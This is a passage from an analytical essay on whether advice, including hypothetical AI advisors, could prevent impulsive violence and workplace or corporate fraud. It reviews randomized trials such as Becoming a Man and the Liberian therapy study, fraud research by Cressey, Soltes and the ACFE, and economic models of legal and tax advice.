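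Heller, Shah and colleagues, including Ludwig, tested the program in two randomized trials, reported in *Thinking, Fast and Slow?* (2015). The first covered 2,740 boys in grades 7 to 10 at 18 schools in poor neighborhoods. Some were offered a year of weekly sessions, after-school sports that used parts of the program, or both. About half of those boys took part, and taking part reduced arrests for violent crime by 45% during that school year. The second trial covered 2,064 boys at nine schools and offered some of them two years of sessions. In the second year, the reduction was 50%.

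In the first trial, the effect on arrests did not last beyond the program year, although participants were more likely to finish high school. Heller and colleagues had no later data for the second trial.

A third trial took place in the juvenile detention center, which typically holds young people for three to four weeks after an arrest. Half of its units replaced much of the boys' television time with group therapy sessions twice a day. These units also began rewarding good behavior and requiring staff to have more education. For 16 months, an algorithm randomly assigned new arrivals to units, although staff sometimes had to override it. Across 2,693 stays, living in a reformed unit reduced the chance of returning to the center within 18 months by 16 percentage points, or 21%. Heller and colleagues can't fully separate the effect of the therapy from that of the other changes, but the rewards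 no longer applied once the boys had left.

They also tested whether Becoming a Man made boys slow down. About half of those in the second school trial played a game in which they could retaliate against a classmate who they thought had provoked them. Boys from the program took 80% longer to decide, but retaliated about as much as the others. The theory predicts only that they will think for longer, since the counselors never tell boys not to fight. Still, the result suggests that a person who stops to think won't necessarily choose peace. In a real fight, a boy who pauses may see reasons to walk away that a classroom game doesn't offer.

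### Weaker results from later trials

The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Preventing Youth Violence* (2018) combines the two school trials with two later ones, for a total of 9,804 young people. One of the later trials had mixed results, and in the other, participants did no better than the comparison group and possibly worse. The University of Chicago Education Lab's *Becoming a Man* reports that neither later trial showed a statistically significant effect on its own.

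Across all four trials, taking part reduced arrests for violent crime by 19% to 37%, depending on the years counted, and only the larger estimate is statistically significant. The Crime Lab looked for differences in the students, the schools and how counselors ran the sessions, but none of the obvious explanations fit its data.

Washington Free Beacon's review of the book, *Gunning for Results*, quotes a footnote in which Ludwig concedes that one can't rule out that the program "has no effect at large scale". The Daily Economy's review, *Can Behavioral Economics Explain America's Gun Violence Epidemic?*, questions such large effects from small and scattered trials. Reading the numbers cautiously, I think the program probably prevents some violence while it lasts, but well under half.

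Arrests for property and drug crimes hardly changed in the combined results, which fits Ludwig's distinction between calculated and impulsive crime. We would expect this if the program helps people slow down but doesn't change whether stealing is profitable.

### Therapy and cash in Liberia

The longest follow-up comes from Monrovia, Liberia. Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan (*Reducing Crime and Violence*, 2017) recruited 999 men who were involved in crime and violence, and offered a random half of them eight weeks of group therapy. The groups met three times a week for three to four hours. The facilitators, most of them former fighters or criminals, taught the men to control impulses, handle anger, and see themselves as ordinary members of society instead of outcasts. A second lottery gave some men in each half 200 dollars.

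Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years*, measured the results with an index of seven behaviors and attitudes, including theft, drug selling, fighting and domestic abuse. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far each group's score differed from that of men who got neither therapy nor the grant. A negative number means less crime and violence.

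| Group | After one month | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy only | −0.25 | −0.08 (could be chance) | −0.20 (p = 0.059) |
| Therapy and cash | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Cash only | −0.08 (could be chance) | +0.13 (could be chance) | −0.08 (could be chance) |

An earlier version of the paper, *Cognitive Behavior Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over 10 Years*, reports that after ten years, men who had received therapy, with or without cash, were about half as likely as the comparison group to do things such as rob people, sell drugs or fight in the street. Almost all of the 30 scholars who made forecasts had predicted that therapy alone would have no effect by then.

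The interviewers found 93% of the surviving men, even though the men often had no fixed address. But the results depend entirely on the men's own reports, and those who had spent weeks learning to see themselves as law-abiding may have been less willing to admit a robbery.

The cash grant greatly improved the men's finances for a short time, but without therapy it produced no clear fall in crime, even in the first month. Most men put the money into small businesses such as petty trading, and most of these failed within a year. Blattman and colleagues suspect that cash helped after therapy because it gave the men a few months to practice their new habits without returning to crime to feed themselves. If so, a better way to make money was not enough to keep many of them from crime until they had also changed how they reacted and how they saw themselves.

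### What delay can do by itself

If the wish to shoot someone passes quickly, delay should save lives even without any advice. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, compared American states before and after they changed how long buyers must wait for a handgun. They estimated that waiting periods, usually of a few days, reduce gun homicides by about 17%. States may have changed in other ways at the same time, so the exact figure is uncertain.

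A waiting period can't affect a ten-minute quarrel between people who already have guns. If it prevents killings, some people must stay angry long enough to go to a gun shop but calm down before they can collect the gun several days later. An advisor would have far more time with these people than with the boy in the restaurant.

Bystanders can also cause a delay. Ludwig once screamed obscenities at a neighbor whose loose dog had run at his own, until a security guard drove up and asked whether to call the police. In Vital City's *Rethinking Gun Violence*, he compares the question to a bucket of cold water. He thinks such interruptions help explain why gun violence fell by 29% in Philadelphia neighborhoods where a program had cleaned up vacant lots, since neighbors then spent more time outside. Someone with a settled plan to kill would simply wait for the neighbors to go in. (Cleared lots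 also leave fewer places to hide a gun, so bystanders may not be the whole explanation.)

But an interrupted fight can start again. Ludwig describes riding with Chicago police to a street brawl between two families that followed a teenage break-up. The officers sent everyone home within 15 minutes. Ludwig asked the sergeant whether that had solved the problem, and the sergeant said they expected to be back later that night.

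### Objections to Ludwig's account

One objection is that fighting back can be a sensible way to protect a reputation, and Ludwig largely agrees. A boy who hands over his lunch money can expect to be robbed again, so he learns to hit back hard to deter others. But Ludwig argues that fighting back becomes a habit, which people then apply where it doesn't help, such as when a teacher tells them to be quiet. The ball exercise supports him, because the boys were wrong about the consequences of asking for the ball. Some boys do judge the danger correctly, though. If backing down would invite more attacks, an advisor may have nothing better to suggest. Heller and colleagues report that a few participants stood up for themselves more often after the program.

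Planned retaliation is a bigger problem for Ludwig's account. His 80% includes shootings in revenge for an earlier altercation, and a man who spends three days looking for his brother's attacker has had plenty of time for slow thinking. So the share of shootings that begin with an argument must be larger than the share that people decide on in minutes, which Ludwig doesn't estimate separately. Some avengers may still be acting on a misreading or in a recurring rage, but others have thought it over and still want revenge.

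Ludwig has a good answer on gangs. In *A fighting chance* (University of Chicago Magazine), he recalls a detective's account of a killing that began when a boy from one gang stepped on the sneaker of a boy from another and refused to apologize. The police could record this as a gang killing, but neither gang had anything to gain from it. Ludwig's book puts the gang-related share of Chicago murders below 9%. In *Guns + Violence*, Sethi reports similar findings from his work with Dan O'Flaherty in Newark, where many killers and victims belonged to gangs but formal gang wars accounted for a small share of murders.

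Sethi also points out that most crimes have several stages. A person may fire a gun on impulse, but has usually thought about whether to get one and which to get. Ludwig accepts that carrying a gun can be a calculated choice, and notes that teenagers who carry guns often say they do it because everyone else does. Sethi's point adds to Ludwig's theory without contradicting it, but it is important for the argument about advice because part of the decision comes much earlier, when the person is calm.

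Finally, the records of motive are thin, as the earlier discussion of American homicides showed. When his Hoover interviewer pressed him on this, Ludwig replied that several kinds of evidence agree. He said that police data from Chicago resemble those from Milwaukee, where various agencies review each case together, and that programs that work only on automatic thinking have cut violence by up to 50%. The comparison with Milwaukee is reasonable, but later trials of Becoming a Man have weakened the argument from the programs. It seems safe to say that arguments lead to more than half of shootings in the American places with good records, but whether most shooters had no time to think is much less certain.

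### Where an advisor could act

None of these trials tested advice that people asked for during a quarrel. The boys in Chicago and the men in Monrovia practiced for weeks while calm, so that they would react differently when there was no time to consult anyone. The fourth premise, that people would ask in time and follow the advice, requires an angry person to stop, explain the situation to an advisor and wait for an answer. Anyone who can do that has already slowed down, which is most of what the programs try to teach.

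Becoming a Man teaches boys to ask what is going on, what they want from the situation, and what the advantages and disadvantages of each solution are. A good chatbot would probably ask an angry user similar questions, but it is hard to get the user to open it during an argument.

In the restaurant killing, the first chance for advice to help came well before that night, when the woman decided to keep a handgun in her car. She had time to ask whether it made her safer and how to keep it locked away from her son. An advisor could have told her how often fistfights become killings when someone has a gun. She might still have chosen to own one, but keeping it in a locked box could have prevented the killing.

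The next chance came during the argument, when she used her phone to text her son. An assistant could have suggested that she step outside, or ask the staff why the man was so upset. But people who feel threatened are more likely to call for help than to ask for advice, and she had good reason to want help. The man presumably had a phone too. He needed someone to tell him that she didn't know the custom, but he seems to have believed that he already understood the situation, so he had no reason to ask.

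Advice was useless once he had thrown the first punch, because the boy had only seconds. A bystander could still have pulled the man away, and a device that was always listening might have shouted a warning or called the police, but that would have been an interruption nobody had asked for. Stopping would have made a great difference at one more moment, after the man ran, but again there was no time to consult anyone.

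After many disputes, a victim's friends may also spend hours or days deciding whether to retaliate, and some will talk it over with somebody. The more of Ludwig's 80% consists of retaliation, the weaker his case that people decide to shoot within minutes, but the more time there is for advice. Some friends, though, will want revenge just as much the next day.

An AI might do more good by helping people practice before any quarrel starts, as the counselors did. It could play the man in line and let a teenager try out different answers. The trials give only limited grounds for optimism. In Chicago, about half of the boys offered the program never came to a session, even though it gave them a counselor, a group of classmates and a chance to skip a lesson.

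## Fraud and cheating by people with much to lose

Unlike someone in a fistfight, a fraudster usually has plenty of time to ask for advice. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), found that the typical workplace fraud runs for 12 months before anyone detects it. Fraud also looks like the clearest kind of instrumental harm, because nearly all fraudsters want money, or a job or reputation that brings them money, and few care whether the victim suffers.

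However, a fraudster who has weighed the risks correctly, like the landlord who keeps foreign students' deposits, has made no error for an advisor to correct. Interviews suggest that many fraudsters hardly weighed the risks. But figures on penalties suggest that some of them would have gone ahead even if they had.

### Embezzlers with a secret problem

The criminologist Donald Cressey interviewed more than 120 imprisoned embezzlers for *Other People's Money* (1953). AGA's *The Fraud Triangle* quotes his hypothesis that people in positions of trust steal when they believe they have a financial problem they can't tell anyone about, see that they could solve it secretly by abusing their position, and can describe the theft to themselves in a way that lets them still feel trustworthy. A bookkeeper with gambling debts, for example, might tell herself that she is borrowing the money and will put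 it back on payday.

Investigators now teach this as the *fraud triangle* of pressure, opportunity and rationalization. According to *Deconstructing the origins of Cressey's Fraud Triangle*, Cressey never used that name, and he developed two of the three parts from earlier work by Svend Riemer.

If Cressey was right, many embezzlers are good candidates for advice. The bookkeeper is in debt, and she hasn't heard of the legal remedies partly because she is too ashamed to ask. An advisor she could consult in private might show her how to negotiate with her creditors. It could also ask how she plans to repay the money if she loses again, which would make it harder for her to call the theft a loan. But a sycophantic advisor might agree that she is only borrowing, which would give her the rationalization she lacks.

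Later evidence supports only part of this account. Klenowski and Copes (2013), in *Looking Back at Other People's Money*, interviewed 25 men in federal prison for crimes they had committed in their jobs. About half mentioned no problem they had felt unable to share, but the men commonly justified what they did. An advisor would have had no secret problem, such as a hidden debt, to help that half solve.

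Both studies also cover only people who stole. Plenty of employees have secret debts and access to the till but never take anything, and neither study compares them with the thieves. So the triangle describes embezzlers better than it predicts who will become one.

### Executives who hardly weighed the risks

Executives seem more likely than bookkeepers to calculate before committing a crime, since calculating is part of their job. For his book *Why They Do It* (2016), Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, corresponded and talked with nearly 50 prominent executives convicted of white-collar crimes. He told ProMarket that he began with Becker's model of crime as a calculation, expecting that the executives had perhaps seen very large benefits or thought that nobody would catch them.

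Soltes found little sign of such reasoning. Scott London, a partner at the accounting firm KPMG who passed on inside information, said that he "never really thought about the consequences", according to Soltes's essay *The Psychology of White-Collar Criminals* (*The Atlantic*, 2016). Sam Waksal, who ran the drug company ImClone, told his daughter to sell her shares after he received bad news about the business. He was worth hundreds of millions of dollars, her shares were worth a couple of million, and he knew that regulators routinely look for such trades. He could have given her the money many times over, so by his own standards the crime was not remotely worth the risk.

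Soltes thinks the executives did not feel they were doing harm. He told ProMarket that he never worried that one of them would take his wallet, although some had cost him far more through his investments in their companies. A thief who takes a wallet has to touch the victim and see the reaction, while someone who trades on inside information may never learn who lost money. Some believed they were doing good. David Myers, the former controller of the telecoms company WorldCom, recalled thinking that the accounting fraud there was helping people, because it seemed to keep the company in business and its workers employed.

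An advisor could therefore describe the likely victims, which may work better here than with an avenger who thinks his victim deserves to suffer. It could also get the executive to think through the next year. Waksal already knew how regulators work, but he might have put down the phone if someone had asked him what they would see.

### What prisoners say afterward

People convicted of fraud have good reason to say that they didn't think, because it sounds better than admitting to a plan, especially to a parole board. One executive joked to Soltes that he had been practicing with his expensive lawyer how to express regret he didn't feel. Others, who had received lenient sentences for testifying against colleagues, told Soltes stories that differed from their sworn testimony. Even an honest person may misremember a decision made ten years earlier that led to prison.

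Soltes wrote to executives whom the authorities had caught, and fraudsters who calculate carefully are probably less likely to get caught. His interviews therefore can't show how most fraudsters decide.

A fraud that lasts for years also takes more thought than Waksal's phone call. In ACFE's cases, only 11% of fraudsters made no attempt to hide what they were doing, and 39% created false paper documents. Someone who forges an invoice every month has thought about the chance of discovery enough to guard against it, but may never have asked whether the whole scheme was worthwhile.

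People's failure to think about the odds doesn't refute Becker either, as Soltes himself points out. Becker's model predicts how behavior changes when rewards and punishments change, and people could respond to those changes without calculating anything. But whether they calculate matters a lot for the argument about advice, because a person who has already compared the gains and losses will learn less from an advisor who offers to compare them.

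### Small misstatements that grow

Some frauds begin before anyone has decided to commit fraud. Schrand and Zechman (2012), in *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, examined 49 American companies that had misstated their earnings and faced action from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. In 13 cases, the main motive was personal gain, such as a bonus or a profit from selling shares. The other 36 seem to have begun with an optimistic figure, which was either an honest misjudgment or a small exaggeration by a manager who expected future profits to cover it.

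To see how this can grow, suppose a company earns 100 million dollars a year. In the first year, a manager who expects business to pick up counts 5 million of next year's profit early and reports 105 million. If business doesn't pick up, the company has only 95 million left to report in the second year. To keep up the apparent growth and report 110 million, the manager has to borrow 15 million from the third year. That leaves 85 million for the third year, so reporting 115 million means borrowing 30 million from the fourth. The false part of the reported profit has grown from 5 million to 30 million in two years, although the manager claimed growth of only 5 million a year.

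To check whether the 36 companies were just unlucky, Schrand and Zechman compared them with companies of similar size in the same industries. Underlying earnings had developed in much the same way in both groups, but the misreporting companies had been more optimistic. They were also hiring new staff while their results were getting worse, which suggests that their managers expected a recovery and weren't relying only on going unnoticed.

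The evidence that these managers were generally overconfident is mixed. They had less performance-based pay than their counterparts, which some theories associate with overconfidence, but they didn't generally differ in education or gender. In two larger samples, companies whose executives scored higher on measures of overconfidence were more likely to face SEC action over their accounts.

An advisor could do the most good in the first year, by asking what the manager will do if the recovery doesn't come and pointing out that admitting to a disappointing year is unpleasant but legal. By the third year, the manager has to choose between confessing to a large fraud now and perhaps having to confess to a larger one later. Confessing now may still be the better choice, but it no longer looks easy.

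Bernard Madoff, who ran the best-known Ponzi scheme (a fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money), told Soltes about a similar path. According to *The Boom and Bust of American Imprisonment*, a review of Soltes's book, Madoff hid his early losses because he expected conditions to change and let him start making the trades he had promised. He could have disappointed a fairly small group of investors then, but he took more money to cover the losses. His account may flatter him, since it presents a planned fraud as an accident, and he also said he knew the rules better than most people.

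The fraud at the 13 companies in Schrand and Zechman's other group looks much more deliberate. These companies more often invented revenue outright or hid debts, and they continued and even increased the fraud after business had improved. A warning about optimistic forecasts would not have prevented it.

### Signs of pressure in workplace fraud

ACFE's study covers a much wider range of people than Soltes's executives. ACFE asked fraud examiners to describe the largest workplace fraud they had finished investigating between January 2024 and September 2025, and obtained 2,402 usable cases from 143 countries and territories. Total losses came to more than 3.4 billion dollars. The median loss was 104,000 dollars, but the average was almost 1.5 million because a few frauds were very large. Owners and executives caused a median loss of 475,000 dollars, compared with 50,000 for ordinary employees.

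The examiners also reported which warning signs each fraudster had shown. The most common was living beyond their means (39%), followed by financial difficulties (29%). About 12% had feared losing their job before or during the fraud. These figures fit Cressey's idea of pressure but are weak evidence for it. An employee who steals $100,000 can afford a better car, so living beyond one's means may be a result of the fraud. Financial difficulties are also common among honest people, and the study did not compare the fraudsters with honest colleagues.

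Excessive pressure from inside the organization was rarer but went with larger losses. The examiners noted it in about 5% of all cases, with a median loss of $532,000, the highest for any warning sign. They noted it in 16% of frauds that falsified a company's financial statements. The losses are large partly because financial statement frauds are big by nature and ACFE counts the whole misstatement as the loss. Still, the pattern fits Schrand and Zechman's finding that in 26 of 36 misreporting cases, the main motive was to meet an internal budget or investors' expectations.

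When a boss sets an impossible target, advice to the subordinate is of limited use. An advisor might help a sales manager explain why the target is unrealistic, or look for another job. The advisor might do more good by telling the boss what people are likely to do when they can't reach the target honestly.

The study includes only frauds that were detected and solved, so it can't show how often fraud fails or how the people who got away with it differ. Those people may well have been under less pressure and taken more care. Small thefts are also underrepresented, because each examiner described only the largest case.

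### Whether fraud pays

Managers caught falsifying accounts usually lose a great deal. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, followed all 2,206 people whom the SEC and the Department of Justice held responsible in cases between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the proceedings, 93% had lost their jobs. Many also lost money on their shares or paid fines, and 28% faced criminal charges and penalties, including prison sentences that averaged 4.3 years.

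Their companies do badly as well. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008), a companion study of 585 companies, found that the damage to a company's reputation cost it about 7.5 times as much as the formal penalties. According to the University of Washington, these companies lost an average of 41% of their market value once the news came out, partly because customers left and lenders charged more. A manager who falsifies the accounts to save the company, as Myers thought he was doing, is therefore taking a very large risk with it.

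But penalties matter only if somebody discovers the fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2023) estimated how often that happens by studying the aftermath of the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old frauds. Dyck and colleagues compared how many frauds came to light at these companies and at others, and concluded that in normal times at most about a third of corporate frauds are detected. They estimated that about 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in a given year. The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies.

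Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal (2018), in *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?*, added up what managers gained and lost in serious cases after 2003. They counted bonuses, share sales and rising share prices as gains, and fines, lost earnings and the later fall in share prices as losses. For example, the finance chief of OCZ Technology gained about 4.6 million dollars, mostly from unrealized increases in the value of his shares, but had a net loss of more than 3 million dollars after the fraud became known.

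The average manager gained $10 million from the misconduct and lost $26.7 million when it was discovered, but 25.9% of managers gained more than they lost. These managers held fewer shares, so they lost less when the price fell, and only 7% of them lost their jobs around the time the misconduct was discovered.

If every dollar is equally valuable, Becker's formula applied to these averages gives a manager an expected gain of 10 − 0.25 × 26.7 = 3.3 million dollars when the chance of discovery is 25%. The expected gain turns into a loss once the chance rises above about 37%. Amiram and colleagues did the calculation separately for each manager and found that misconduct would have been worthwhile for 78% of them at a 5% chance of discovery, just over half at 25%, and 28% at 95%.

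These figures make fraud look better for managers than it is. Amiram and colleagues left disgrace out of their estimates, and they also removed anyone under criminal investigation from the SEC cases because they couldn't put a price on prison. Most of their cases came from lawsuits and corrected accounts, where the average cost to managers was about two to three times the average gain. In the SEC cases it was nearly four times the gain, and only 2.7% of that small group came out ahead. The mix of cases probably also explains why only 39% of all their managers were fired, while almost everyone in Karpoff and colleagues' study lost their job. Fraud was therefore probably worthwhile for fewer than half of managers, though the share is unlikely to be close to zero.

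Ordinary employees face different risks. In ACFE's cases, 68% of the fraudsters lost their jobs, but victims reported only 54% of cases to the police or other authorities. Of the reported cases, 72% ended in a conviction, or about 39% of all cases. More than half of the victims recovered nothing. Mason Wilder, ACFE's research director, told Security Management (*New Report Highlights Limitations of Relying on Background Screening as Fraud Prevention*, 2026) that some fraudsters don't regard dismissal as serious because they can find another job with the same weakness to exploit. Senior people tend to face lighter consequences. Employers fired only 52% of owners and executives, and the Darden School of Business reports that executives are 23% less likely than other defendants to face criminal prosecution for similar white-collar crimes.

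### People who cheat less than they could

If fraud often pays, why isn't it more common? Economists have studied this with games in which lying is completely safe. In a version by Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi (2013), players roll a die where nobody else can see it and report the number. Higher numbers pay more, except that a six pays nothing. Nobody can tell whether a particular player lied, but if everyone were honest, each number would come up about a sixth of the time. From the reports, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimated that about 39% of players were honest and about 20% lied as much as they could. Many of the rest seem to have lied a little, for instance by reporting a four.

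Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019) combined 90 such studies with more than 44,000 players in 47 countries. On average, players gave up about three quarters of the money they could have gained by lying, and higher stakes made little difference. Abeler and colleagues think the best explanation is that people want both to be honest and to look honest.

In a second review, Philipp Gerlach, Kinneret Teodorescu and Ralph Hertwig (2019) covered 565 experiments with four kinds of game. They also found a great deal of honesty, but the size of the reward did affect how honest people were, as did their age, their gender and the type of game. They saw strong signs of publication bias, meaning that researchers had published striking results more often than dull ones. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that many people pass up safe and profitable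 lies.

The stakes in these games are tiny compared with an executive's bonus, and nobody loses a career. But they do ease the worry that people who overestimate the risk of getting caught will do more harm once an advisor corrects them. The players already know that there is no risk, and most still hold back. For such people, what matters more is whether the advisor gives them an excuse. Someone who wants to feel honest may cheat more if an advisor tells them that everyone rounds up. (Whether people cheat more when an AI does the lying for them is a separate question, which later experiments address.)

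### Reminders and ethics training

If people care about being honest, a reminder at the right moment should help. For some years, the best-known evidence for this was a 2012 paper, since retracted, by Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman. It reported that people were more truthful when they signed an honesty statement at the top of a form instead of the bottom. In 2020 the same researchers and two colleagues tried to repeat the result and couldn't. The journal retracted the paper after the scientists who write the blog Data Colada showed in 2021 that somebody had fabricated the data in its car insurance experiment.

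Data Colada later reported signs of tampering in another of the paper's experiments. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found she had committed research misconduct. Gino and Ariely both deny falsifying data. The affair cast doubt on much of what people thought they knew about dishonesty, since the two were among the field's most prominent researchers. Soltes had told ProMarket in 2016 that both did such work well.

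In another famous study, published in 2008, Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported that students stopped cheating on a test after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. When 25 laboratories repeated the experiment for a 2018 report, recalling the commandments did not reduce cheating. Nobody has shown that the original study relied on false data. An advisor would probably achieve little by adding a line about honesty to its answers.

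Longer training may achieve more. Zachary Kowaleski, Andrew Sutherland and Felix Vetter (2020) studied an American exam for investment advisers, which from 2010 devoted less space to rules and ethics and more to technical matters. Among advisers in the same firm, place and year, those who had passed the older version were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. They were also more likely to leave employers that had scandals. This is fairly good evidence because the advisers didn't choose the exam for its ethics questions, although the two groups entered the profession at different times.

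ACFE's figures on fraud awareness training are much less convincing. Organizations that trained both staff and managers had a median loss of $84,000, compared with $150,000 for those that trained neither. But large organizations train people far more often than small ones do and also have more auditors, so the training may not be the cause. ACFE also reports that 71% of the employees whose tips exposed a fraud had received training, and concludes that trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit such a tip. But 67% of all the organizations in the study trained their employees, so one would expect a figure close to 67% even if training had no effect.

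In an article summarized by the Police Registration and Services Board, an Australian public body, Soltes explains why training often fails to carry over to real decisions. In a classroom, the teacher points out which decision matters, other people offer different opinions, and the group may have an hour to discuss it. At work, nobody points out the decision, and the person makes it quickly and alone. An AI advisor could offer a different opinion and a chance to think, but only if the person notices that there is a decision to ask about.

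### Frauds that advice could have stopped

When the investor Ben Horowitz ran a software company, he routinely consulted an outside lawyer, so he didn't have to notice legal problems himself, as Soltes recounts in Harvard Magazine's *What leads executives to break the law?*. His finance chief proposed backdating stock options, which means pretending that the company had granted them on an earlier day when its shares were cheaper. Many technology companies did this, and the auditors and lawyers at her previous employer had approved it. Horowitz's lawyer went over the law six times and told him the practice wasn't legal. The finance chief later went to prison briefly for what she had done at her previous company. Horowitz believes that good advice helped keep him out of prison.

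This case fits every premise of the argument that better advice reduces harm. Horowitz wanted to compete for staff, which he could do legally. He did not know the practice was illegal, he asked the lawyer in time, and the lawyer was frank. But the approval at the other company shows that an expert can also give the wrong answer, and a chatbot that had learned from what most technology companies were doing might have given the same one.

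Frank advice would probably also have stopped a fair number of the optimistic misstatements that Schrand and Zechman describe, if it had come in the first year. It might have stopped some of Cressey's embezzlers, who had a problem they couldn't tell anyone about. Such people may find it easier to tell an AI. Waksal is a harder case. He was badly mistaken about his own interests, but he could act immediately by phone and had no doubts that might have led him to ask for advice.

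For other people, the fraud was a reasonable bet. A manager who holds few shares in the company, has a large bonus at stake and works for a board that dislikes publicity might expect to profit even if the fraud comes out. So might an employee whose firm would rather dismiss a thief quietly than call the police. An advisor could refuse to help, or tell them about the people they would be robbing, and some of them would care. But if they asked only about their chances, an accurate answer might encourage them.

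## When human advisors reduce wrongdoing and when they assist it

An accurate answer about the risk of getting caught encourages some people and discourages others, depending on what they believed before they asked. Lawyers and accountants have long given such answers. Economists have modeled how this advice should affect behavior and, for tax returns, have measured its effects. Their results suggest that people who pay someone to prepare their taxes hide more income than they would have on their own.

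### A model of an advised wrongdoer

Suppose that a person does a harmful act whenever

G − B − M > A

- *G* is what they gain from the act.
- *B* is the penalty they expect: the chance they see of getting caught, multiplied by what it would cost them.
- *M* is the moral cost, meaning how much money they would give up to avoid behaving that way.
- *A* is the value of the best alternative they know of and would have to give up. It is zero if they know of none.

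G and B come from Becker's model of crime. Advice can replace B with the true expected penalty, or raise A by revealing a better alternative. It can also provide uplift by making the act more profitable or safer. An advisor can change M by describing the victims or assuring the client that everyone does it.

The same advisor can both prevent and enable harm, as in a hypothetical case where a barber and a florist share an accountant. Each could save 5,000 dollars in tax by hiding some cash sales, and each would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid feeling like a cheat. If the tax office notices, hiding the sales will cost 15,000 dollars in back tax, interest and fines. The true chance of this is 20%, so the expected penalty is 3,000 dollars.

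The barber thinks the chance is only 5%, which makes his expected penalty 750 dollars. Hiding the sales seems worth 5,000 − 750 − 1,000 = 3,250 dollars to him, so he does it. The florist thinks the chance is 50%. Hiding the sales seems worth 5,000 − 7,500 − 1,000 = −3,500 dollars to her, so she declares everything.

Both now ask the accountant about the risk and learn the truth, which makes hiding sales worth 1,000 dollars to each. The accountant also mentions a cheap loan for small businesses. It would be worth 2,000 dollars to the barber, who wants to renovate, but the lender will turn him down if his books show too few sales. He therefore declares his sales and takes the loan. The florist has no use for a loan, so she starts hiding sales.

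| What the client knows | Barber | Florist |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own guess about the risk | Hiding seems worth 3,250 dollars: hides | Hiding seems worth −3,500 dollars: honest |
| The true risk | Worth 1,000: hides | Worth 1,000: hides |
| The true risk and the loan | Worth 1,000, loan worth 2,000: honest | Worth 1,000, no use for the loan: hides |
| All of this, and how to cut the risk to 5% | Worth 3,250, loan worth 2,000: hides | Worth 3,250: hides |

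The accountant doesn't lie or help anyone hide anything until the last row, but the honest answer about risk led the florist to evade taxes.

She would have stayed honest even after hearing the true risk if her conscience had made her willing to give up more than 2,000 dollars to avoid cheating. Many people seem willing to make this kind of sacrifice. In *Behavioral Factors in Tax Preparer and Tax Compliance Choices* (Alm, Yan and colleagues, 2026), participants in laboratory experiments chose a tax preparer and decided how much income to report. Many gave up substantial expected earnings rather than underreport.

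Heavier penalties could have prevented it too. If getting caught cost 30,000 dollars, the true expected penalty would be 6,000 dollars. Hiding sales would then be a bad bet for anyone who knew the odds, even someone with no conscience.

### What legal advice is worth to the client and to everyone else

In *Legal Advice about Contemplated Acts* (1988), Shavell asked when people will get legal advice before they act and whether society benefits if they do. Advice is worth paying for only if it might change the client's decision. Its value to the client depends on what the change saves them, while its value to society also depends on how the change affects other people.

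In *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice*, Kaplow and Shavell (1992) compared these two values under two common rules for accidents. Under *strict liability*, people pay for all the harm they cause, however careful they were. Under *negligence*, they pay only if they were not careful enough.

Suppose a factory's waste can be expected to do $20,000 of harm to people downstream. A $5,000 filter would reduce the harm to $6,000. The owner will install it only if a lawyer explains the law.

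Under strict liability, the filter reduces what the owner has to pay the victims by 14,000 dollars. The filter costs 5,000 dollars, so she is 9,000 dollars better off. Society gains the same amount, because harm also falls by 14,000 dollars. She will therefore pay up to 9,000 dollars for the advice, which is what it is worth to society.

Under negligence, an owner with a filter has been careful enough and owes nothing, even for the remaining 6,000 dollars of harm. The filter now saves her the full 20,000 dollars, so she gains 15,000 after paying for it. She would pay a lawyer 12,000 dollars for the advice, although its benefit to society is only 9,000 dollars. Kaplow and Shavell call the demand for advice excessive under negligence because people spend too much on it, even though it still reduces harm.

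The result is worse when the lawyer knows about a mistake the courts will make. Suppose the owner would have installed the filter without advice, but the lawyer tells her that courts wrongly treat this kind of waste as harmless. She leaves out the filter and saves 5,000 dollars, while people downstream suffer 14,000 dollars of extra harm. She would be willing to pay 4,000 dollars for advice that leaves society 9,000 dollars worse off, even before counting the lawyer's time. The court won't make her pay for the harm under either liability rule. Kaplow and Shavell accordingly found that demand for advice about the legal system's errors is excessive under both.

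The favorable results depend on victims suing and courts making the owner pay in full. The landlord who keeps foreign students' deposits does not face such a system, so learning how rarely tenants sue from abroad affects him in the same way as learning about a court's mistake. The theory therefore supports giving people accurate legal advice mainly where the law already works well.

People also often see a lawyer only after the act. The lawyer can't prevent it then, but people who expect to have a good lawyer may be more willing to commit it. Kaplow and Shavell (1990), in *Legal Advice About Acts Already Committed*, illustrate this with a defendant who can reveal either of two pieces of evidence and doesn't know which one the court will favor. He thinks there is a 90% chance that revealing evidence A will cut his penalty to 2, and a 10% chance that it will leave the penalty at 8, in which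 case revealing only evidence B would have cut it to 3.

Without a lawyer, he reveals A and expects a penalty of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6. A lawyer would know which evidence to use, so having one lowers his expected penalty to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1. If the act is worth 2.3 to him, he will do it only if he can count on having a lawyer.

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1827 that this makes legal advice undesirable. Kaplow and Shavell disagree, partly because lawyers also reassure people who would otherwise avoid useful activities for fear of being penalized by mistake. The state can also raise penalties to offset the effect of lawyers, but the higher penalties would also apply to people who already know the law and have gained nothing from a lawyer's help.

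Confidentiality makes people more willing to consult a lawyer and to tell the lawyer more, but this reduces harm only if the advice they then get does.

### What tax preparers do to tax returns

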